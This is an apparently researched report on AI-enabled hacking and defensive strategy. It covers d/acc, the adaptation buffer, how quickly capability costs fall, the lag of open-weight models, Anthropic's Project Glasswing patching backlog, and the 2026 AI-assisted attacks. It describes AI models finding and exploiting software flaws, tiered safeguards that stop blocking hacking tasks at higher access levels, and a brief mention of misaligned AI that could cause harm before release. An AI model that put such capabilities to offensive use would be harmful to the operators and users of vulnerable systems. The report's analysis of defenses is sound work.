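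Buterin's alternative combines public access to models with widely distributed defenses, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). He argues that open-weight models weaken the closed companies' advantage and give more people the means to defend themselves. They also give attackers the same means. His case for open models therefore depends on the defenses that accompany them, as he himself warned in the 2025 essay that spreading technology without attention to defense leaves a constant risk of catastrophe wherever attackers have the advantage.

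### Whether defenses decentralize power

Defensive technology can also strengthen rulers. A medieval castle was an excellent defense, and it helped its lord control the surrounding peasants. Buterin uses castles as an example of what d/acc should avoid, in effect conceding that ease of defense does not guarantee freedom. Who controls the defenses also matters. The Swiss example is weaker evidence than it seems, because Afghanistan's mountains have hindered many invaders without giving Afghans a free government.

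Digital security has often favored large organizations. Buterin observes that the fight against spam concentrated email among a few big providers, because their filters treat messages from small, unfamiliar servers as suspicious. Websites that block privacy tools to keep out abusers have made it harder to browse anonymously. Even some of his favorite technologies depend on one company. Starlink, for example, kept Ukraine online during the war, but SpaceX operates the satellites and can decide who gets service. Buterin warns about this kind of choke point elsewhere in the same essay.

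Disease monitoring raises the problem more sharply. A sewage sample combines traces from thousands of people and reveals little about any of them, whereas a network of personal air testers could record where each owner went. Buterin's 2042 scenario protects the owners with zero-knowledge proofs and differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to data to hide each person's contribution. These methods can work, but a health ministry has to choose them, and in an emergency officials may prefer a system that gives them names. The extreme case is the "freedom tag", a hypothetical defensive device that would put everyone under central surveillance, continuously recording their surroundings so that the authorities could stop a catastrophe.

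Nielsen doubts that even open-source tools decentralize much power. Anyone may legally rewrite an open-source browser, but very few people have the skill and time, so most must accept what its makers give them. The same would be true of an open-source vaccine or air tester. Nielsen is right that most people would still depend on experts, but open designs let independent experts look for hidden flaws and let another manufacturer take over if the first abuses its position. This weaker decentralization seems achievable, though it has to be designed into each technology and protected afterwards.

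### When the first disaster is too large

Another weakness of Buterin's examples of past success is that people solved those problems only after great harm. London's air was even dirtier in the late 19th century than during the Great Smog of 1952. Buterin notes that as late as 2014, smog in China was shortening lives by an estimated five years or more. These cases support the claim that deliberate effort can repair the damage technology does, but they don't show that the effort comes in time. Buterin himself believes a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors to make repairs.

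The objection weakens d/acc less than it does general optimism about technology, because d/acc aims to build defenses before the danger arrives. Cryptographers are already building defenses against future quantum computers. People can also install air filters and store spare supplies without knowing exactly what form an attack will take.

Nielsen's most serious concern is about dangers that no defense could stop. These "recipes for ruin," as Nielsen calls them, are technologies that could destroy civilization and would be trivial to make once someone discovered how. Nobody knows whether any exist. If they do, Nielsen sees no sensible protection except continued ignorance, and d/acc has no method for deciding what people should avoid learning. Even a soft pause would only delay their discovery by a year or two.

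## The adaptation buffer: using the time before a capability spreads

Buterin's soft pause would give defenders a year or two to prepare. They already get a few months without one, because the most capable AI models usually run only on their developers' computers until someone publishes an open-weight equivalent. Toner calls the time between when people know a dangerous capability is coming and when it is widely available an adaptation buffer. In a 2025 essay, she proposes that governments and companies use this time to build defenses instead of trying to permanently stop the capability from spreading.

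### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Training the world's best AI model costs about 3.5 times as much each year as it did the year before, according to *Trends in AI* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. But once one company reaches a given level of performance, others can match it for less and less money as researchers find better training methods and data and as chips improve.

Toner concludes that policies can have two kinds of target. A frontier target covers the most advanced models at any given time, whatever they can do. A fixed-capability target covers a set level of skill, such as enough to help a novice hack the American power grid. Export controls on chips may work for a frontier target, because training a leading model can take hundreds of thousands of top chips, and a buyer can't easily hide an order of that size. The controls don't work against someone who needs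 only eight chips. Preventing terrorism requires a fixed-capability target, because a model that can help with an attack stays just as dangerous after better ones appear.

Nuclear weapons are the usual model for denying access to a technology, so Toner imagines a world in which a bomb needs less uranium, and less enrichment, every year. Inspectors would start with a few large facilities but eventually have to watch everyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The inspections would become more intrusive and less effective. Bomb-making never became that easy, but Toner writes that an AI task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

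The same problem affects laws that cover any training run above a certain size. As the computation needed for a dangerous model falls, regulators have to keep lowering the threshold, and the law covers more and more people. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, predicts that such rules will eventually become infeasible, for example if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

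### How fast the cost falls

A simple formula describes the fall. If a capability costs C₀ to develop when it first appears, and the cost drops by a factor of k every year, then after t years it costs

C(t) = C₀ / kᵗ

A capability that costs $100 million at first would cost $1 million after about 4.2 years if its cost fell by a factor of three each year (k = 3), or after two years if it fell by a factor of ten (k = 10). In those two years, the cost of training the best model would rise from $100 million to about $1.2 billion at Epoch AI's rate.

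An early example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2020 for at least $4.6 million in computing costs. Bernardi and colleagues report that two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost, which makes k about 3.2.

More recent estimates vary widely. They mostly measure the computation needed to train a model to a given level, which is the largest part of k. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this computation falls by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) is a factor of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its figure of 60 by averaging over many capability levels with subjective weights. Taking the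 median instead gives 16.

| Yearly factor k | Time to fall from $100 million to $1 million | Time to fall from $100 million to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |
| 3 | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10 | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 50 | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |

Cheaper hardware shortens these times a little. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, which would raise a k of 10 to about 15 and cut the two years to 1.7. Denial gets harder under all of these estimates, but they don't settle whether it could last for most of a decade or for little more than a year.

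Ho explains that the range is so wide because companies often don't disclose how much computation they used, and most tests of AI ability become too easy before anyone can follow a trend for long. The buffer also depends on where the savings come from. Some come from imitation. In one early experiment, a small model trained to copy a larger one called BERT kept 97% of BERT's ability for 3% of the training computation. Other savings grow with the size of the training run. One modern design was about 6 times as efficient as an older one in a small run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. A group with a small budget may therefore gain less than the big companies do, so the right-hand column of the table is probably too pessimistic.

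Most attackers would run a model that somebody else had trained rather than train their own, and running models is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given score on standard tests falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a steeper drop in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared two models on hacking tasks that both could reliably solve. The closed model Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28.

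### Where the buffer starts and ends

The buffer starts with a credible forecast, which may come before any model has the capability. For example, OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Toner considered this warning clear enough to conclude that the buffer for that capability had begun and that work on defenses should start.

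The adaptation buffer usually ends when someone publishes an open-weight model with the capability. It can also end by accident, as when Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company began sharing it with researchers on request.

Toner supports two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to forecast earlier, for instance through uplift trials, in which a company measures how much its model helps people with the steps of making a weapon. The other is to delay general access to the capability for a limited time. Companies already do this when they keep their newest models private. Developers of open-weight models can do it too. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model while it completed safety work, as Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

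Suppose tests show in January that AI will soon be able to sabotage a common type of factory controller, and an open-weight model can do it by the following January. Manufacturers have had 12 months to fix the controllers. If better tests had shown this the previous September, manufacturers would have had 16 months. If the developer had also held back the model's weights for three months, they would have had 19. The earlier warning doesn't limit anyone's access to the model, though it may turn out to be a false alarm. The delay also keeps the model from hospitals and researchers who would have used it well during those three months.

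### How long open-weight models take to catch up

Open-weight models are about half a year behind the best closed models in hacking skills. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model and performed about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had by then reached 171. Mantell and Stewart urge caution because some of the scores come from only a few tests.

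The lag is shorter for general abilities. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it from the first day a publicly available closed model matched the best open-weight model's score. As of December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. By this measure, Chinese developers' willingness to publish weights cuts the lag roughly in half.

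It is hard to tell whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found a cyber lag of six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months in July 2026. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, gives an average lag in general abilities of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or not, so public scores may make open-weight models look closer than they are.

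The buffer can be longer than these lags because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. A good forecast would start it earlier still. Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026 alongside Project Glasswing, an effort to repair software before attackers had anything similar. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, argues that GLM-5.3 has since reached the same level. If so, this buffer lasted less than six months after the announcement. Epoch AI's scores suggest that a little of the buffer was left in October, since Mythos Preview scored 165.

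Either way, a few months is very little time for the work Toner suggests, which includes helping the operators of critical infrastructure rebuild their security practices, developing a universal flu vaccine and stockpiling protective equipment. If a defense takes two years to build and open-weight models follow the leaders by six months, the work has to start 18 months before any company has the dangerous capability, based on a forecast that one will.

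The cost formula gives a rough estimate of how much more time a ban on open-weight models could add. If every country enforced the ban and no weights leaked, attackers would have to train their own model. A group with $1 million would then have to wait two years at k = 10, or about four at k = 3, before it could afford a capability that first cost $100 million. That would be much longer than six months, but it assumes perfect enforcement everywhere, including in China, and the delay would still be temporary.

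### From use to impact

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to decide which defenses to build. They trace harm from AI through five steps: a company develops a capability, the capability spreads to more people, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to a wider impact. Denial targets the spread of the capability, and adaptation targets the three later steps. Avoidance makes dangerous use harder or more costly, defense keeps the use from causing the initial harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards.

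In the main example, a criminal uses a new model to write spear-phishing emails, fraudulent messages tailored to each recipient, to steal secrets from an arms manufacturer. The manufacturer can make this harder by keeping its employees' names and contact details private. It can defend itself by training employees to recognize such emails and by requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. If the criminal steals weapon designs and sells them to a foreign government, there are still remedies. The manufacturer may have planted false documents among the real ones. Its own government can give engineers reasons not to work for the buyer, who may need their practical knowledge to use the designs.

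Bernardi and colleagues use the example to illustrate the method and don't claim that these particular measures are the best ones. Societies have to repeatedly assess new risks, choose responses, carry them out and check whether they worked. Sometimes they act early, as when two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI tools that find software flaws to become widespread. At other times they act much too slowly for a buffer measured in months. Measures against smoking, for example, took decades to arrive after its harm was widely understood.

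Bernardi and colleagues also see a continuing role for restrictions. They write that rules for only the most capable models of the moment may stay feasible, while rules for everything above a fixed level would cover ever smaller developers and perhaps one day individual citizens. Toner separately drew a similar distinction.

### One chokepoint

Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that denial is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, access to capable models. If that chokepoint fails, it fails for every kind of attack at once. By contrast, DNA companies can still screen their orders even if a hospital has poor computer security.

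Nuclear nonproliferation also depended on a chokepoint, but enriched uranium is hard to do without. Even so, preventing the spread of weapons took an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent material in AI, where the main techniques are well known and rivals can match the leaders within months. This overstates the case a little, because advanced chips are scarce. But chips are a chokepoint only for developers who need huge numbers of them.

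The essay's other concern is that restrictions would escalate. A government determined to deny access would have to restrict open-weight models, and then access to capable closed ones. It might end up licensing each release and deciding what research people may share. Kapoor and Narayanan want supporters of such controls to say in advance where they would stop. They recall that after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein's first draft of a bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime.

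Kapoor and Narayanan were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees that AI is changing the job market slowly but worries much more than they do about its dangers. By their account, Thompson argues that AI develops abilities even its developers do not foresee and could quickly become dangerous in many fields, so the history of earlier technologies is a poor guide. He concludes that AI is "abnormal", the sort of technology that "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" to keep companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan complain that he is vague about what the restrictions would be.

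Thompson's point about unforeseen abilities is a serious problem for adaptation, because the buffer starts with a forecast. If nobody expects a capability, defenders lose all the time before someone discovers it. AISI reported that two models in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its tests began in 2023. A surprise of that size is a good reason to hold a model back while defenders catch up, but a weaker reason to restrict it permanently, since the surprise is over once people know what the model can do. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise think testing models before release could give defenders more time if governments did it well.

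Some governments seem to have stopped relying on access restrictions to keep AI hacking capabilities from attackers. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organizations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can limit powerful hacking AI to well-meaning users.

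### When the buffer is too short

Toner worries most that defenses may come too late during a period of very fast progress, when several new kinds of attack become possible within a few years, amid an economic upheaval or an international crisis. The buffer for each threat might be manageable by itself, but the buffers would overlap, and the same officials and engineers would have to deal with all the threats using the same budgets.

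A buffer can also end without warning if someone finds a technique that makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, because developers can't take those copies back. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models it tested, and says its results probably understate their abilities slightly.

Some people hope that having newer models than attackers will always keep defenders safe. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. But the newer models' repairs still have to reach places like water plants, and she warns that changing operators' practices there could be extremely difficult.

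The idea of a buffer doesn't fit misaligned AI well, because the buffer ends when a capability spreads, and a misaligned model could do harm before anyone outside its developer had a copy. Toner leaves that danger out of her argument. She is more hopeful about restrictions aimed at the frontier, such as export controls that reduce how many companies or countries can train the most advanced models, and chip features that might help the United States and China verify each other's compliance with an agreement.

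## Project Glasswing: repairing software before attackers have the same AI

Project Glasswing put an adaptation buffer into practice. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on April 7, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company did not release the model to the public, but gave it to organizations that maintain important software so that they could repair their code first. They found flaws very quickly, but repairs have been much slower, especially in free software that volunteers maintain.

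### From discovery to installation

A vulnerability goes through several stages before users are safe from it. Discovery produces only a suspicion, for example because a program crashes or a line of code looks wrong. In verification, also called triage, someone reproduces the problem, judges how much damage an attacker could do with it, and checks whether a fix already exists. In disclosure, the finder privately reports the flaw to the software's maintainers. The maintainers write a patch, test that it doesn't break anything else, and release it, and users then have to install it.

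Installing a fix can take a long time because programs contain other programs. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The flaw would let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website belongs to a particular bank. The library's maintainers have fixed it, but a device that uses wolfSSL stays vulnerable until its manufacturer includes the fix in an update and its owner installs that update.

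In the meantime, the patch can help attackers. They can compare the new version of a program with the old one to find the lines that changed, which show where the flaw was. They can then work out how to exploit it on machines that haven't been updated, and AI makes this work faster and cheaper. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicted that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly lead to more attacks on systems that lack the latest security fixes.

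The software industry therefore keeps new flaws secret for a while. By convention, whoever finds a flaw publishes the details 90 days after discovering it or, if a patch comes out before then, about 45 days after the patch. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May 22 progress report with the same title as the announcement, explains that the company follows this convention.

### A model reserved for defenders

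The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave more than 40 other organizations access to the model, bringing the total to about 50. It promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

Some of the flaws had survived years of checking. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another flaw had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. Maintainers had patched both flaws before Anthropic described them.

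Anthropic withheld the model because it lacked safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse, as did every other company as far as it knew. In June it extended access to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of these new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

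Partners that checked their own software found vulnerabilities within weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. After a month, the partners had together found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical, the two highest severity ratings.

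The total reached at least 129,000 verified flaws of all grades between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic surveyed only some of its partners and thinks the true effect was at least five times larger. These totals count discoveries, though, and a partner may need months after verifying a flaw to get a fix to its customers.

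### The open-source backlog

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can inspect and reuse. Companies build many of their products on such code, but the people who maintain it are often volunteers.

By May 22, the model had flagged 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 90.6% (1,587) were real and that 62.4% (1,094) deserved a high or critical rating. If the rest were similar, the 6,202 would include nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

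Far fewer of the flaws had reached maintainers. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to them and that they had patched 75, or 14%. Another 827 confirmed flaws had not yet been reported.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. First, maintainers still had most of the usual 90 days to fix the flaws. Second, Anthropic had probably missed some patches, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Third, maintainers were overloaded. They were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design patches. They took an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw.

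Companies fixed their own code much faster than open-source maintainers did. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and suggests fixes, customers used a less capable public model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. A company can tell its engineers to repair its code, while an outsider who finds a flaw in an open-source project has to report it and wait for a volunteer to fix it.

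The backlog has grown since then. The table compares the May and November totals for flaws of all grades. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reproduced the May totals, and the November totals come from Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard.

| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
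| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws that were patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Maintainers patched roughly 100 flaws a month over this period. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even with no new reports. Some of the backlog will need no repair, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check.

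Lack of time alone no longer explains the shortage of patches. The 90 days had passed by late August for all 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported by May 22. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, about 60% would still have had no fix in November. Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals, so the true share could be somewhat lower. The dashboard also counts a flaw as patched once the software's maintainers release a fix, whether or not anyone has installed it.

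Human capacity still limits verification too. By November, reviewers had checked only 6,376 of the 37,966 suspected flaws, or 17%. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Anthropic wrote in October that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Anthropic then launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. This gets findings to maintainers sooner, but it also leaves the checking to them, and they were already short of time.

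AI could also do some of the repair work, and many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches. But The Hacker News reports that the security companies 1Password and Veracode have shown that AI-written patches can introduce new flaws, so someone who understands the code still has to review them.

In August, Anthropic set up a $35 million fund for open-source security. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the fund will support patching, automating more of the process, and designs that resist whole classes of attack. It provides Claude usage credits rather than cash. The credits will help most if AI can reliably do the checking and patching, and much less if projects mainly need to pay more people.

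### Disputes over the numbers

Security experts outside the project have questioned its results. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier welcomed the discoveries but found it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of the vulnerabilities. He also objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details.

Releasing descriptions of the flaws early would have shown attackers where to look. As a compromise, Anthropic publishes a hash of each description in a public ledger. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a document, and nobody can practically reconstruct the document from it. Once Anthropic publishes a description, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches the earlier entry. A match shows that Anthropic didn't invent the finding afterwards, but outsiders can't judge how serious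 the flaw was until the description is public.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, is harsher. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that only 217 flaws in the ledger were marked as fixed as of November 2. That was 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 suspected flaws in between. Over the same two months, the number of entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670.

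The figure of 217 probably understates the number of repairs. Anthropic's dashboard lists 629, and Garrity's search of public records found 442 officially numbered flaws credited to Anthropic. Garrity also compares the fixes with all 37,966 suspected flaws, most of which nobody has reported to the maintainers. The share of reported flaws that have a patch is a fairer measure of how maintainers are coping, and at 12% it is still low.

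Garrity's doubts about the quality of the reports are more convincing. Anthropic now says that 94.2% of its findings are real, but its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decide not to fix. By contrast, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 reports they received from Anthropic, confirmed six as minor and had yet to decide on nine. Curl is only one project, but each false alarm takes time that its maintainers could have spent on a real flaw.

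Attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 flaws. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could also mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers learned of them, which was the purpose of the project. The count doesn't cover the thousands of flaws that remain secret.

### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic wrote in June that it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Some were already close. By May, OpenAI had a hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which, like Anthropic, it offered to defenders but not to the public, according to The Hacker News (2026). The Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group had also reported significant progress with its own system for finding flaws. RUSI, a British defense research institute, concluded that this kind of capability was likely to spread and could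 not be contained by controlling a single model.

Anthropic gradually widened access. By mid-June it had released Claude Fable 5, a broadly available model of this class that blocked cybersecurity work that could help attackers as well as defenders. In August, it let business customers scan their own code with Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but can't give the model other instructions. Anthropic considers this much safer than direct access, because a criminal can't use the tool to ask for an attack.

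In October, Anthropic opened three levels of access to security professionals who pass its checks. In a test of 50 hacking tasks on Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards blocked every task at the first request without special access. At the lowest level, meant for purely defensive work, they blocked 46. At the next level, for people an organization has authorized to test its security by attacking it, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards. From that level up, preventing misuse depends mainly on choosing trustworthy customers.

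By autumn, attackers who could not pass these checks could instead use the best open-weight models, which were at or near the level of Mythos Preview. So for about six months, few people other than defenders had been able to use a model this good.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

On November 24, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers took software security professionals had built to test defenses and ran it with cheap open-weight models or with closed models bought from illegal resellers. The AI agents in these systems search exhaustively, learn from failed attempts, and cost little to run against many targets at once.

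According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses the agents found was new, and the tools gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker lacked. A forgotten password key or an unprotected connection between two programs might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an agent can find it in minutes. The agency concluded that established good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

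This is encouraging, with two reservations. The NCSC can judge only the attacks it knows about, and while it notes that current tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, later ones may be quieter. Organizations have also had the same advice for many years without following it. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), a press release, links their exposure to a habit of buying "tech on the cheap". One of the agency's technical chiefs, David Chismon, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defenses are not yet mature enough to rely on.

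The increase was especially sudden in Japan, where the privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorized access to personal data in the first half of October, or about 52 a day, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). It had received 303 in all of September, about 10 a day, and 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year. The breaches since April affected a cumulative 260 million people, a total that is twice Japan's population because it counts many people more than once. The wave also hit South Korea, according to Sim and Teo's *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* (2026).

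It is less certain how much of this was due to AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) attributes many of the attacks to AI tools, but the totals combine attacks made with and without AI. Companies may also have looked harder for breaches, and reported them sooner, once the attacks were in the news. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* suggests that AI has removed the language barrier that used to make Japanese companies difficult targets for foreign criminals. If so, even perfect patching would not have prevented some of the increase, because it had nothing to do with finding software flaws.

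On December 5, the FBI warned that campaigns using AI had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

Glasswing could have done little about many of these attacks, because it looks for mistakes in code that other organizations depend on. It doesn't find a key left on a public server or make a retailer install last year's update. The autumn attacks are therefore weak evidence of whether Glasswing's repairs worked. They do suggest that attackers don't need flaws as subtle as the one in FFmpeg while so many organizations leave easier ways in.

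### Outages and hurried patching

Faster patching is the obvious response to faster attacks, but it has risks. The Record quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, telling organizations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI exposes flaws hidden for years. Each update can break something that depended on the old version, so careful operators test it first.

A series of outages between November 11 and 17 drew attention to this danger. Failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or a link between the failures. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

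The only evidence that hurried patching was to blame concerns the National Security Agency's outage, which the director of national intelligence attributed to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. It would be a mistake to assume the same cause for the other failures, since large computer systems also fail for ordinary reasons and a few may fail in the same week by chance.

Even so, one such outage at a well-funded security agency shows the difficulty a hospital or water company faces. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that the ratings agency Moody's had found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. On December 1, after two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, the NCSC advised organizations to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). An operator that patches in one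 day instead of three months will have much less time to check whether an update stops its pumps.

Some defenses avoid this trade-off because they work even when a patch is late. The NCSC also advised connecting fewer systems to the internet, since attackers can't easily reach a machine that isn't online. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, logins that require more than one proof of identity, and detailed logs that help staff notice an intruder. These measures are older and cheaper than Mythos Preview, and they would probably have done more against the autumn attacks.

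### A defense that depended on denial

Glasswing strengthened defenses, but it had a head start on attackers only because Anthropic withheld the model from them. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview on April 7 without effective safeguards, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws on the same day as the maintainers. They could have used the first flaw they found, while the maintainers would still have had to verify each flaw, patch it and distribute the fix.

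This denial worked partly because Anthropic needed only to control its own model for a few months. It did not have to keep the capability from everyone forever or persuade other governments to cooperate. The case therefore supports Toner's argument for using a temporary delay to build defenses, but it gives little support to the hope that a delay can become permanent.

It also shows that a delay achieves little if repair stays slow. Six more months at the summer's pace would have produced about 600 more open-source patches and left nearly 3,900 reported flaws unpatched. If maintainers could have patched 1,000 flaws a month, they could have dealt with all 5,087 reports in the time they had. For open-source software, more maintainers or reliable automatic patching would have helped more than a longer head start.

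Anthropic began with companies such as Microsoft and Apple, which made sense because one repair to their software can protect hundreds of millions of users. But Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals to need the most advanced defensive tools, and by June it had approved about 200 organizations. The small businesses, schools and local utilities with the weakest security had to rely on others to repair their software, and then had to install the updates themselves.

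Relying on one company's model also conflicts with Buterin's condition that defenses should not increase central power. Anthropic decided who could use the best available tool to inspect their own software, and the American government could overrule the company's decisions. When the Commerce Department's export order led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 in June, defenders lost access for 18 days along with everyone else.

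## Proven software and stronger encryption: removing weaknesses in advance

Project Glasswing's repairs removed one flaw at a time, and maintainers could not keep up. Programmers can sometimes make a whole class of flaw impossible, either by using a language that prevents it or by proving that a program is free of it. Both methods also rule out flaws nobody has found yet, so defenders don't have to find them before attackers do. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, an essay by Galois, a company that specializes in such proofs, argues that AI could make them practical on a large scale and free defenders from racing to patch the next flaw.

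### Memory-safe languages

Many of the worst software flaws are memory errors. A program stores each piece of data in a reserved part of the computer's memory. The older languages C and C++, which most operating systems and browsers use, don't check that the program stays within that part. If the program writes past the end, it overwrites something else, and an attacker who controls what it writes can sometimes take over the machine. Microsoft and the team behind Google's Chrome browser have each attributed about 70% of the serious security flaws in their products to memory errors.

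Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors. Rust's compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions, rejects code that might use memory after releasing it. It also adds checks that stop the program before it goes outside its slots. An attacker may still be able to crash the program, but can't take it over this way.

Organizations can benefit from memory-safe languages without rewriting all their old code. Google began writing most new Android code in these languages and left most of the old code alone, and the share of Android's vulnerabilities that were memory errors fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Google attributes the drop to flaws being most common in new code, because people gradually find and fix those in old code. But leaving old code alone is riskier now that AI can find flaws people missed for decades, like the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD.

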